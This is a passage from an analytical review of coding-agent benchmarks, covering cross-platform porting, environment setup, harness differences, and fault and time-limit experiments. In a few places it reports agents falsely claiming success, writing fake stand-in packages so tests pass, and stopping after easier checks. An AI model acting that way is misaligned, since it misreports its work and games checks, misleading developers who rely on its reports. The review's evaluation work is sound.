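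The sample is also small. Although 65 tasks passed validation, the six published Windows scores are all multiples of one-sixtieth, so the models apparently attempted 60. If so, Claude-4.5-Sonnet solved 18 and GPT-5.5 solved 16. If GPT-5.5 had solved two more, Claude would not overtake it at any value of w. If Claude had solved four more, the break-even point would be 54% instead of 78%. With 60 tasks, a score of 30% is compatible with a true solve rate between about 20% and 43%.

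Even GPT-5.5's 11.6-point lead on Linux may come partly from differences in the tasks, because the two models apparently didn't attempt the same set. GPT-5.5's scores for C and C++ are consistent with a set of 66 tasks, and Claude-4.5-Sonnet's with a set of 48. For Java, the numbers are 102 and 62.

Finally, the harness changed along with the operating system. Win-agent has tools similar to SWE-agent's, but nobody has tested the two on the same operating system, so we don't know how many of the 13 points GPT-5.5 lost are due to Win-agent.

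### Restoring support for a second operating system

*OS-BENCH* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can port software from one operating system to another. Real projects often support one system first and add others later. For example, the networking library libuv gained a function for configuring multicast messages on Unix on 21 January 2012 and its Windows counterpart two days later. The two versions do the same thing, but each is in its own file and uses its own system's interface.

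Jin and colleagues didn't take tasks from commits (recorded sets of changes) like these, because one port may be spread over several commits and mixed with unrelated changes. They used differential coverage, which means comparing the lines of code that run on each system:

1. Build a project natively on Linux and on Windows, run its tests on both, and record which lines run.
2. Pick out the lines that run on only one system. A language model and then human reviewers discard those that differ for other reasons, such as a different selection of tests.
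3. Delete the code for one of the systems and put harmless-looking placeholders in its place. A language model does this, and people check the result.
4. Run the tests again on that system. Tests that passed before the deletion and no longer pass become the fail-to-pass tests.

The agent then has to restore the missing support while working on the system that lacks it. The 140 tasks come from 111 projects in C, C++, C#, Go and Rust. The agent restores Linux support in 91 tasks and Windows support in 49. The average task involves seven files and about 271 lines of platform-specific code, which makes it much larger than the average change in SWE-bench Verified.

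The deletions make the tasks somewhat artificial. Jin and colleagues told the language model to avoid placeholders that raise errors, because those would show the agent where to look. In a real port, a missing function often causes a compiler error or a message that the system isn't supported. Agents might therefore find missing code more easily in ordinary work than in these tasks.

### The effect of checking both systems

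Grading has two stages. The patch must first pass all the required tests on the target system, where support was missing. Then, on the source system, it must pass every test that the complete project passed there. The second stage would matter to a developer because a patch that adds Linux support isn't much use if it breaks the Windows version.

The best agent on the Linux tasks, Claude-Opus-4.8 in OpenHands, passed both stages on 24 of 91 tasks (26.4%). The best on the Windows tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol in Win-agent, did so on 10 of 49 (20.4%).

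| Model | Linux tasks, SWE-agent | Linux tasks, best harness | Windows tasks, Win-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 25.3% | 26.4% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 18.7% | 24.2% | 20.4% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 11.0% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20.9% | 20.9% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.9% | 20.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 11.0% | 17.6% | 4.1% |

Jin and colleagues point out that every model scored lower on the Windows tasks than in its best Linux harness. However, this comparison favors Linux, because it takes the best score from three Linux harnesses but there was only one harness on Windows. Comparing Windows scores with those from SWE-agent is fairer, because its tools are the most similar to those of Win-agent, the Windows harness. Five models still did worse on Windows than with SWE-agent, but GPT-5.6-Sol did slightly better, scoring 20.4% on Windows and 18.7% on Linux.

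The second stage of grading more than halved the solve rate of GPT-5.6-Sol in Claude Code on the 91 Linux tasks. The model passed the first stage on 50 tasks (54.9%), but only 22 of those patches (24.2% of all tasks) also had a validated pass on Windows. On the Windows tasks, the same model in Win-agent had a smaller drop, from 26.5% to 20.4%.

The apparent difficulty of Windows therefore depends heavily on the grading rule. GPT-5.6-Sol scores 28 points lower on Windows than in Claude Code on Linux if patches need to work only on the target system, but less than four points lower if they have to work on both. The first rule is enough for a team that runs its software only on Linux servers, but the maintainers of a cross-platform library like libuv need the second.

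The fall from 54.9% to 24.2% doesn't measure how often agents carelessly break things. The agent could run tests only on the target system, and its instructions set passing all the regression tests there as the final goal. They mentioned the source system only as the one the project was first developed on, and didn't ask the agent to keep the project working on it. An experienced developer would probably protect the source system anyway, but an agent told to do so might have failed fewer tasks there. Unreliable tests could also have contributed, since a single failure on the source system rejects the whole patch. Jin and colleagues note that their figures don't show why individual patches failed the second stage.

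### Failures by type of platform difference

Jin and colleagues also break down GPT-5.6-Sol's failures by the platform differences each task involved. A platform conditional is code that runs only if the program detects a particular system. System interfaces are the functions a program calls to have the operating system do something, such as start a process. Encoding covers differences in how systems represent text, including the characters that end a line. The table gives the share of tasks the model failed, with Claude Code on the Linux tasks and Win-agent on the Windows tasks.

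| Task involves | Linux tasks: failed on target | Linux tasks: failed on either system | Windows tasks: failed on target | Windows tasks: failed on either system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform conditionals | 43.7% | 76.1% | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| System interfaces | 52.5% | 78.7% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Paths | 44.6% | 78.6% | 78.1% | 81.2% |
| Encoding | 57.6% | 81.8% | 81.2% | 93.8% |
| Other compatibility code | 57.8% | 82.2% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

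No single type explains the low scores. Under the stricter rule, 76% of Linux tasks and 80% of Windows tasks failed, and most rows are within a few points of those averages. Encoding on Windows has a higher failure rate, but it covers only 16 tasks, of which 15 failed, about two more than the average rate would give. A task can also belong to several rows, so a failed task that involves paths may have failed for another reason.

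A closer look at 35 of the failed Linux runs showed more general problems. In 18 of them, the agent left at least one file with missing behaviour untouched. In 19, including some of the same runs, it checked its work with fewer tests than the benchmark required. For example, an agent working on the file-comparison tool difftastic finished with a test run that skipped a required test because the project ignores that test by default.

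Agents also miss files and skip tests on issues that aren't specific to an operating system, and trouble finding the right code was a leading cause of failure on both systems in SWE-bench-Live. This is some evidence that general kinds of failure carry over to platform work, though the hidden deletions in OS-Bench probably made missed files more common.

### How much the harness mattered

OS-Bench ran every model on the same 91 Linux tasks in three harnesses, so it measures differences between harnesses better than differences between operating systems. Claude-Opus-4.8 solved 24 tasks in OpenHands, 23 in SWE-agent and 18 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 16 in Claude Code and 10 in SWE-agent. Claude-Sonnet-5 had the widest range, from 10 in SWE-agent to 21 in OpenHands, but its scores count a task as solved if either of two runs succeeded. The paper doesn't report repeated runs for the other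 models, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

No harness was best for every model. Both Claude models did best in OpenHands, and two of the three GPT models did best in Claude Code. Claude-Opus-4.8 did worst in Claude Code, which its own developer makes. Having more tools didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude-Opus-4.8 both solved more tasks in SWE-agent than in Claude Code, even though SWE-agent lacks Claude Code's tools for planning tasks and delegating parts of them to other agents.

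The grading rule could also change how the harnesses ranked. With GPT-5.6-Luna, OpenHands solved more tasks than Claude Code when only Linux counted (46.2% against 41.8%), but one fewer when success was required on both systems (16.5% against 17.6%).

Changing the harness on Linux moved GPT-5.6-Sol's solve rate by 5.5 points, while its best Linux score and its Windows score differed by 3.8 points. A small gap between Linux and Windows may therefore not be due to the operating system if the harness also changed.

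### What a paired experiment would need

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their platform comparison mixes differences in tasks, models and harnesses. For example, Go makes up 37% of the Windows tasks but 22% of the Linux tasks, and agents did badly at Go on both systems. If GPT-5.6-Sol kept its Windows solve rate in each language but faced the Linux mix of languages, its overall Windows score would rise from 20.4% to about 23.3%, less than a percentage point below its best Linux score. This adjustment relies on very few tasks per language, but it shows how easily task selection can produce most of a gap in scores.

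To isolate the operating system, researchers would need to give an agent the same tasks on both systems. The experiment would need:

- general bugs and features from projects that run on Linux and Windows, so that the task makes sense on either;
- the same model, limits and harness on both systems;
- the same hidden tests, restricted to those that the correct repair passes on both;
- several runs of each task on each system, because an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time.

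The 111 projects in OS-Bench already build and run natively on both systems, so the most laborious preparation is done. Researchers would still have to add ordinary tasks and a harness that works in both kinds of container.

Keeping the harness the same includes keeping the way it handles command input the same, as well as its list of tools. Some commands prompt the user before they act, for example to confirm that a file should be deleted. If the harness closes the command's input, the command may take a default answer or quit, but if the input stays open, the command may wait until it times out. In a Linux experiment in *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), this choice alone moved Llama-3.3-70B from seventh to third place among eight models. If a harness handled input differently on Windows, researchers could easily mistake the result for an effect of Windows.

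The experiment could also separate the operating system from the shell. PowerShell runs on Linux, and Bash runs on Windows through Git for Windows, so each task could have four versions:

| | Bash | PowerShell |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | The usual benchmark | Changes only the shell |
| Windows | Changes only the operating system | Changes both |

If agents did badly with PowerShell on both systems, better training or instructions on its syntax should help. If they did badly on Windows with either shell, the cause would more likely be file paths, locked files or build tools, and switching shells wouldn't solve the problem. Every combination tested uses a real system and a real shell, unlike experiments that remove Linux tools to imitate Windows.

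Experiments should record the number of steps and the time as well as the solve rate. In one session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an agent used an unsupported `&&` in PowerShell and ran the commands separately only after the developer reported the error. A mistake like this wastes the developer's time but may not lower the solve rate.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than either existing Windows set. If an agent's result differs between the two systems on one task in five, and each task is run once on each system, researchers would need about 150 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop, and about 600 for a five-point drop.

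The isolated effect of Windows may not be the most useful number for someone choosing an agent, because deployed harnesses also differ between operating systems. For example, OpenAI had to find a separate way to restrict what its Codex agent can do on Windows, and rejected the built-in AppContainer because it suits programs that know in advance what they need to access. Developers on Windows get both the operating system and the Windows version of the harness, so a company should compare the products its developers would install. The paired experiment is more useful to an engineer trying to improve an agent. Neither study tested a commercial harness on Windows, so their Windows scores don't directly describe the products a company would buy.

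The size of the gap may also change quickly from one model to the next, so it would be unwise to apply an average drop from older models to a new one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, was the first Codex variant that OpenAI trained to work reliably in Windows environments, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes Coding Leap With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Launch*. Other models may have had more or less training of this kind. OS-Bench, published in October 2026, covers newer models than SWE-bench-Live/Windows does, but it doesn't include Claude Fable 5, which led Terminal-Bench in June.

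### Why macOS is missing

Neither study has results for macOS, although roughly a third of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2024 survey used it for work. Li and colleagues wanted to test it but found no public macOS image they could control from a command line. They blame Apple's policy of not allowing anyone to publish macOS development containers.

Researchers can still test agents on macOS. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) runs it in a virtual machine inside a Linux-style container, which starts in 30 seconds and adds about 1 GB of disk space per copy. An earlier benchmark rented physical Macs in the cloud and took 15 minutes to reset after each task. The new setup makes it much more practical to run hundreds of tasks several times each.

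MacAgentBench mainly tests desktop work, such as creating calendar events and editing presentations. Only 44 of its 676 tasks fall under development, and because each original task has four variants, these probably come from only 11 originals. They involve using programs like the code editor VS Code, and the benchmark doesn't include resolving issues in a codebase. Its best result, 73.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, is therefore weak evidence of how well a coding agent would work on a developer's Mac.

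Benchmarks of software for Apple devices don't necessarily test agents on Macs. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 tasks from the iPhone app of the social media company Xiaohongshu, and the best agents solved 12%. Its tests inspect the text of the patch without compiling or running the app. The result is evidence of how agents perform on a large codebase in Apple's programming languages, but they could have written every patch without using a Mac.

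macOS is a Unix system and its default shell, zsh, accepts most of the commands that agents write for Bash. Results from Linux may well transfer to it better than to Windows. But differences like the one in `sed` remain, and building an iPhone app requires Apple's own tools, which don't run on Linux. A small paired experiment on cross-platform projects would show whether the first kind of difference matters much. For iPhone apps there is no Linux result to transfer, so researchers would have to test agents on a Mac from the start.

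## Experiments in which the agent must prepare the environment

In the Windows and Linux experiments, the agent started with projects that already built and ran. A developer who has just copied a repository to a new machine must first get the project running, and may ask the agent to do it. Benchmarks that use prebuilt containers don't measure this work, but several newer benchmarks do.

### What preparing a project involves

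On a bare machine, an agent has to:

1. Find the toolchain, meaning the right version of the language and its build tools. A project from 2019 may not run on the current version of Python.
2. Resolve the dependencies by choosing versions of every package that work together, and install any system libraries those packages need.
3. Compile the code, if the language requires it.
4. Find the test command, which the documentation may not mention.
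5. Run the tests and interpret the result. A few may fail because of the very bug the developer wants fixed, or because they need a database, so a failing test doesn't always mean the setup is wrong.

RepoLaunch, the tool Li and colleagues used to make their Windows containers, divides this work among several agents. One picks a starting image with an operating system and a language toolchain. Another installs and compiles everything, searching the web when it gets stuck. A third checks that most of the tests pass and returns the project for another attempt if they don't. Li and colleagues inspected 100 projects that had passed this check and found two incomplete builds.

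### Build success by language and system

The table shows how often RepoLaunch built the projects it attempted. All rows except the last are for Linux, and the Python result comes from an older version of the tool.

| Projects | Built | Attempted | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 402 | 437 | 92.0% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 439 | 493 | 89.0% |
| C and C++ | 822 | 997 | 82.4% |
| Java | 396 | 508 | 78.0% |
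| Python | 528 | 693 | 76.2% |
| Go | 217 | 300 | 72.3% |
| Rust | 422 | 585 | 72.1% |
| Windows, all languages | 227 | 322 | 70.5% |

The Windows rate is only slightly below the rates for Go and Rust on Linux, while the rates for different languages on Linux vary by up to 20 points. The comparison between operating systems is also rough. The Windows machines had 16 GB of memory and the Linux machines had 1 TB (shared between many builds), but the agent could take 90 steps on Windows and only 60 on Linux.

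The causes of failure varied too. In C and C++, 61% of failed builds ran out of time or memory, and Li and colleagues think higher limits would fix most of these. In JavaScript and TypeScript, the most common problem was working out how to run the tests. On Windows, a fifth of failures came from dependencies the agent couldn't install. Some failures were unavoidable because the source code was broken at that point in the project's history.

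### Comparison with a general-purpose agent

RepoLaunch's results may be better than what most developers would get, because most would ask an ordinary coding agent to set up a project. Li and colleagues compared RepoLaunch with SWE-agent on 152 cases from three established benchmarks, choosing versions of each project that were as far apart in time as possible.

| Model | RepoLaunch: built | SWE-agent: built | RepoLaunch: built and found the right tests | SWE-agent: built and found the right tests |
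|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 62.5% | 64.5% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.9% | 77.6% | 69.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 90.8% | 81.6% | 83.6% | 52.6% |

The last two columns give the share of all 152 cases in which the agent also recovered the known fail-to-pass tests. Recovering them required a program that reads the result of every test, which benchmark builders need but most developers don't. The build rate is therefore closer to what a developer would notice.

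SWE-agent with Claude-Sonnet-5 built slightly more projects than RepoLaunch did with GPT-5. A newer model made up for the lack of a specialised harness, so setup rates measured a year ago are probably too low for current agents. But all 152 cases come from benchmarks whose creators excluded projects they couldn't get running, and agents would presumably do worse on those projects.

### Removing search, instructions and prepared images

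Li and colleagues also removed parts of RepoLaunch one at a time, using the same 152 cases on Linux and a sample of 200 on Windows.

| Version of RepoLaunch | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, plus a file editor | 84.9% | 68.0% |
| Standard | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Without web search | 71.7% | 51.5% |
| Without instructions for the language | 72.3% | 52.5% |
| Without the prepared image | 67.1% | 46.0% |

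(The 72.3% is doubtful. The paper gives the count as 86 of 152, which is 56.6%.)

The prepared image contains a language's toolchain but none of the project's own dependencies, so it provides much less than a SWE-bench container. Even so, removing it lowered the success rate by 11.8 points on Linux and 14.5 on Windows. The 2.7-point difference between the two could easily be chance. The average number of steps per build also rose, from 25 to 31 on Linux and from 41 to 59 on Windows. The drop in success contradicts a statement elsewhere in the paper that the images save steps without affecting success.

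A developer who regularly works in a language already has its toolchain installed, so their environment is closer to the standard version. A newly rented server may be closer to the bottom row. The web search result is relevant to companies that restrict internet access, but a network that also blocked package downloads would hinder an agent far more.

### Environments that look ready but don't run

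Li and colleagues counted a build as successful if most tests passed. Weaker checks can make agents look much more successful. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to set up 44 machine-learning research projects from 2024 or later. The agents started in a container with working drivers for two graphics processors (GPUs) but no machine-learning software. They could add files but not change the project's own code. Hidden checks then tested whether the installed software could detect a GPU and whether the project's training or inference program would start.

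| Agent | Detects a GPU | Runs on the CPU | Runs on one GPU | Runs on several GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex | 79.5% | 58.6% | 44.2% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code with GLM-4.7 | 90.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 51.7% | 41.9% | 37.5% |
| NexAU with DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 | 93.2% | 55.2% | 48.8% | 34.4% |

Not every project supports every mode, so the columns cover 44, 29, 43 and 32 projects respectively. Small differences between columns are therefore hard to interpret, but the different project sets can't explain the fall from around 90% to under 50%, because the first and third columns cover nearly the same projects.

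Meta's Sapiens project uses a package called mmcv, which Python can import even if its compiled GPU code is missing. The training program needs that code, which must match the installed versions of two other pieces of software. Two agents each produced an environment of more than 11 GB in which the GPU was visible, but the training program failed when it first tried to load the missing code.

The choice of check can also change which agent looks best. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 tied for first at detecting a GPU but came last at running on one, though the gap there was only three projects. Agents' own reports were also unreliable. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 wrongly reported 20 times that something worked, while Codex did so four times, partly because Codex left a field blank when it was unsure. A false report could send a developer looking for a bug in code that was fine.

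Ordinary Python projects have the same problem. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a result from *SetupX* (2026) in which 90% of repositories passed a scan for missing imports, but only 38% passed when Python imported the packages. Passing tests don't prove that the environment works either, because agents in Matter's experiments often wrote a fake replacement for a package they couldn't obtain.

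Newer models still have trouble with research code. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 51 published research projects and a fresh Linux machine without GPU drivers. An attempt passed if the finished environment could run a small version of an experiment from the project's paper. GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 51.0% of the projects and GPT-5.4-Mini on 7.8%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself, often after checking something easier than the task required. Rankings depended on the type of project here too. GPT-5.3-Codex beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro 52% to 32% on AI projects but lost 53% to 63% on computer-systems projects.

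### Whether 65% of attempts fail at setup

*GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes 65.04% of agents' failures to environment setup, so setup failures made up a smaller share of all attempts. Its tasks required agents to use an existing repository for a job such as colouring an old photograph or extracting data from a PDF. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim Li and colleagues use to motivate RepoLaunch, that agents resolving GitHub issues in GitTaskBench failed to build a working environment in 65% of cases.

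The best agent in the main experiment, OpenHands with Claude 3.7, solved 48.15% of the 54 tasks. If setup caused 65% of its failures, the average share, it would have failed at setup on about 34% of tasks. But the share varied from 24% to 85% across the eight combinations of harness and model that Ni and colleagues broke down, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular agent. Raising the limits on time and steps improved success, which suggests that some agents ran out of time during installation.

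In March 2025, an agent described in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* recreated the correct historical environment for only 20–30% of repositories when it had no reference commands. The models from that experiment are now old, and setup has improved a lot since. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better recent comparison of setup and fixing, using 489 issues from the SWE-bench family. Six models attempted the setup alone, starting with just an operating system and the language, and separately attempted the fix alone in a prebuilt container. Each model succeeded more often at setup (45–78%) than at the fix (29–40%).

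Setup is therefore probably no longer the main obstacle for projects like those in SWE-bench. But somebody had already put these projects in a container, and the results for GPU research code are much worse. Setup rates also depended on the source of the issues, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 setting up 85% of the projects from SWE-bench Verified but 66% of those from SWE-bench Pro.

### Splitting a combined score

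When an agent has to prepare the project and then solve the task, a single score combines two success rates:

```
P(solved) = P(ready) × P(solved | ready)
```

Here P(ready) is the chance that the agent gets the project running, and P(solved | ready) is its chance of solving the task if it does. Very different agents can get the same combined score:

| | Gets the project running | Solves the task once it runs | Combined score |
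|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Agent E | 80% | 50% | 40% |

A company whose projects already build should choose D, because D would solve 80% of its tasks and E would solve only 50%. An engineer improving D should work on installation, but the same work would help E much less. The combined score is not enough to reach either conclusion.

The formula assumes that an agent can't solve a task without running the project. That isn't quite true of benchmarks that test the patch in their own container, because an agent can sometimes write a correct fix just by reading the code. For these benchmarks, the formula needs a second term, `P(unready) × P(solved | unready)`.

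Multiplying setup and fix rates measured in separate experiments can give the wrong combined rate. Suppose half of a company's projects are simple, with a 90% chance of setup and a 60% chance of a fix once the environment is ready, and half are complex, with a 50% chance of setup and a 20% chance of a fix. The average rates are 70% for setup and 40% for fixes, which multiply to 28%. But the combined rate is 54% for simple projects and 10% for complex ones, which averages to 32%. The product of the averages is too low because simple projects are more likely to reach the fixing stage, so the tasks attempted there are easier than average.

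The two stages can also affect each other. Setup uses time and tokens that the agent could have spent on the fix. But in SWE-Cycle's combined sessions, where agents also wrote tests, the average score for whether the environment ran was 90–98% for five of the six models, compared with 69–85% when they did setup alone. Guan and colleagues attribute this to agents finding faults in the setup when they run the code later, then repairing them. Some of the improvement may come from the scoring, since the setup-only rubric requires the tests to pass, while the combined rubric only requires the test program to find them.

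No model solved more than 13.5% of issues in the combined sessions. Full marks also required good new tests and a clean code review, so the difference between this result and a 40% solve rate can't be attributed to setup alone. To isolate the effect of setup, researchers would need to have agents attempt the same issues from both a prebuilt container and a bare machine, grade the fixes by the same rule, and record whether the project was running at the end of each session.

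### How much setup failures should count

Many developers start an agent in a project that already builds. They set up the project once, perhaps months ago, and have since given the agent hundreds of tasks there. For them, a benchmark with prebuilt containers is more realistic, and requiring the agent to install everything for every task overstates how often setup is a problem.

This objection is right: setup failures should count only as often as they occur in the target setting. If u is the share of sessions that start with an unready project, the transport formula gives an expected solve rate of:

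```
(1 − u) × P(solved in a prebuilt environment) + u × P(solved from a bare machine)
```

SWE-Cycle's separate results give a rough idea of the effect. The last column is the product of the other two, so it is an estimate with the weaknesses described above.

| Model | Setup alone | Fix in a prebuilt container | Estimate from a bare machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 40.1% | 31.3% |
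| GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 39.7% | 28.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.0% | 37.8% | 27.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3% | 34.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 66.5% | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.4% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

If a team starts one session in ten on a bare machine, Claude Sonnet 4.6's expected solve rate falls only from 40.1% to 39.2%, so the team can mostly ignore setup. A service that starts every task on a new machine can expect a rate closer to 31%, unless someone prepares an image in advance.

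The ranking is mostly the same in prebuilt containers and on a bare machine, but MiniMax-M2.7 leads Qwen-3.5 by two points in the containers and trails it by five on the bare machine. Qwen-3.5 moves ahead overall once about 29% of sessions start without a prepared environment. MiniMax-M2.7's two-point lead could be chance, so a company choosing between these models might reasonably prefer Qwen-3.5 even if few of its sessions require setup.

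Counting sessions may still understate how much setup failures matter, because a failed setup can block all of the developer's work in that project, not just one task as a failed bug fix does. However, a developer can often supply the missing password or name the right version in a few seconds, and none of these benchmarks lets the agent ask.

The experiments also start from clean machines, whereas a developer's unready project is often half-installed, with old packages that conflict with new ones. This might be easier for an agent, because most of the work is done, or harder, because the agent has to work out what to remove. Researchers could test this by breaking working containers in common ways, such as upgrading one package or deleting a system library. A company can measure its own value of u by running each project's test command before the agent's first action and recording whether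 it works.

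## Experiments with faults, resource limits and different machines

An environment that works when the agent starts can still fail later. The network may drop out during a download, or a build may run out of memory. These failures can affect the solve rate by changing the patch the agent produces, or by changing the verdict on a patch they didn't affect.

Take the date library with the leap-day bug. If the network fails while the agent is installing the test runner, the agent may skip its tests and hand in a faulty repair. If the grading machine has outdated time-zone data, a correct repair may fail one of the pass-to-pass tests. As a formula:

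```
P(success) = Σpatch P(patch | environment during the work) × P(pass | patch, environment during grading)
```

Researchers measure how the environment affects the agent's work by running the agent in several environments and grading all its patches in the same one. They measure how the environment affects verdicts by regrading stored patches in several environments, which costs much less because no model has to run.

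If a benchmark rejects correct patches, its score is too low, but the patches developers get are no worse. Faults that make an agent write worse patches will also do so for developers whose environments have the same faults.

Scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Researchers who add a fault and run each task once therefore can't attribute a three-point drop to the fault.

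### Faults during the agent's work

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, rebuilt 200 tasks from users' sessions with DuMate, a commercial agent platform. Only 89 of the tasks involve coding, and 62 of the 200 combine coding with producing other content, such as a written report. The benchmark makes the environment difficult in three ways:

- **Insufficient.** The container has Python and some general utilities, but not the packages a particular task needs. The agent gets two processors, 8 GB of memory and 30 minutes.
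- **Unstable.** Every 45 seconds, a program may make website names unreachable for 6 seconds (with a probability of 35%), slow the connection and lose data for 10 seconds (45%), or block certain destinations for 8 seconds (25%). Tools that read text from images also fail or stall.
- **Noisy.** The folder contains old files that have nothing to do with the task. In one experiment, Niu and colleagues added more, including outdated copies and files with conflicting values.

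Each network fault in DuMateBench ends within ten seconds and is active for only about 4% to 10% of the run, so an agent that waits and tries again will usually connect. Retrying doesn't help when a company firewall blocks a site all day, so an agent that handles DuMateBench's network faults well could still fail on a company network.

The study has no comparison runs without the missing packages and network faults, so we can't tell how much they lowered the scores. A sample of failures gives a rough idea. Of 50 unsuccessful runs with Claude Code, only three failed mainly because of the environment or a dependency, compared with 12 of 50 for DuMate's own agent. Another 16 of the Claude Code runs stopped early or ran out of time, though, and the faults may have used up some of their time.

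To test the effect of added files, Niu and colleagues ran five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, with the original folders as a baseline and with up to ten files per task copied or altered. The scores in the last two columns are out of 100, and those in the last column are calculated from the losses the study reports.

| Agent | Loss in points | Original folder | Most added files |
|---|---|---|---|
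| DuMate | 1.67 | 85.48 | 83.81 |
| Hermes | 20.08 | 81.81 | 61.73 |
| Claude Code | 18.53 | 81.39 | 62.86 |
| OpenCode | 10.45 | 79.82 | 69.37 |
| OpenClaw | 9.49 | 58.21 | 48.72 |

Hermes fell from second place to fourth, and OpenCode rose from fourth to second. All five agents used the same model, so the harness probably explains much of the difference. Only two points originally separated second place from fourth, so small changes in score could have reordered them. OpenCode's lead of at least 6.5 points over Claude Code and Hermes in the cluttered folders is stronger evidence of a real difference.

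A checklist makes up 30% of each score and an AI judge's opinion of the finished files makes up the other 70%, so the scores aren't solve rates. They also cover all 200 tasks together, and the coding tasks might show a different pattern. The tasks come from DuMate's users, which may favour DuMate. The experiment would still be worth repeating on coding tasks alone, because old copies and conflicting versions are common on developers' machines and rare in a fresh benchmark container.

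### When tool calls fail

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler fault, failed tool calls, on tasks unrelated to coding. The agent fills gaps in a schedule, for example by choosing courses that fit a limit on credits. In one experiment, each tool call failed with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30%. The model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, did worse at 10% and worse again at 30%, especially on tasks with many gaps. The paper shows these results only as heatmaps, for one model and one kind of schedule.

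An agent could in principle complete the same tasks despite random failures by repeating each failed call until it works. At a 30% failure rate, it would need 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as many calls. The model averaged 156 steps per task without faults and had a limit of 600, so the extra calls would fit within the limit on a typical task. The lower scores suggest that the model didn't always recover by repeating the call, though the hardest tasks may have reached the limit.

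Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, got a more reassuring result. They made tools fail with a probability of 20% and defined fault robustness as:

```
fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults    (at most 1)
```

They defined environment robustness in the same way, for harmless changes such as a different date format or a renamed field in a tool's output. Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 on both measures. Scores still varied between models when the request was reworded without changing its meaning.

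Rabanser and colleagues also used non-coding tasks, drawn from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and from τ-bench, which supplied 26 customer-service tasks. Faults may have had fewer chances to do damage in these tasks than in schedules that take 156 steps. Coding sessions can be long too, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to them.

Agents with the same ratio can also differ in ways that matter to a buyer. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% and one that falls from 50% to 45% both have a ratio of 0.9, but the first loses nearly twice as many tasks. A company needs the solve rates with and without faults, as well as the ratio, to predict how agents will rank under faults.

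Faults can have harmful effects that solve rates don't measure. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) found unsafe actions in 64.9% of 2,000 runs of simple file, script and web tasks with simulated errors.

### Time limits

An agent can fail a task because a slow environment makes it run out of time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had reached the time limit. This figure excludes runs stopped by provider outages, login errors or crashed containers, which made up about 27% of all runs. Some of those problems are specific to large evaluations, but developers have to deal with any they encounter.

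The time limit also affected comparisons between agents. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap mostly disappeared. With GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2's main disadvantage was its speed, so the choice of harness might matter a lot to a developer who wants an answer in ten minutes but little to one who leaves an agent running overnight.

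Terminal-Bench 4.0 largely removes the effect of time limits by giving every task a limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than usual, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Of those eight, two had become too easy, two led models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

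The new limits make the benchmark a cleaner test of what an agent can eventually do, but not a better predictor of its performance for a developer who would stop it after 20 minutes. The time allowed changes how the agents compare, so a single score at eight hours doesn't show how they compare at 20 minutes. The maintainers could publish the share of tasks each agent had solved after 10 minutes, 30 minutes, an hour and so on. Buchanan and colleagues drew such curves for six agents, and GLM 5.1 needed much less time than the others to solve a large share of the tasks.

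Terminal-Bench's new version numbers also distinguish changes to the agent's task from changes to the grading. The first number changes when something in the agent's environment or instructions changes, so operators must run the agents again. The second changes when only the grading changes, so they can regrade the stored results. The third changes for edits such as corrections to the documentation, and operators can keep the old scores.

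### Grading the same patches again

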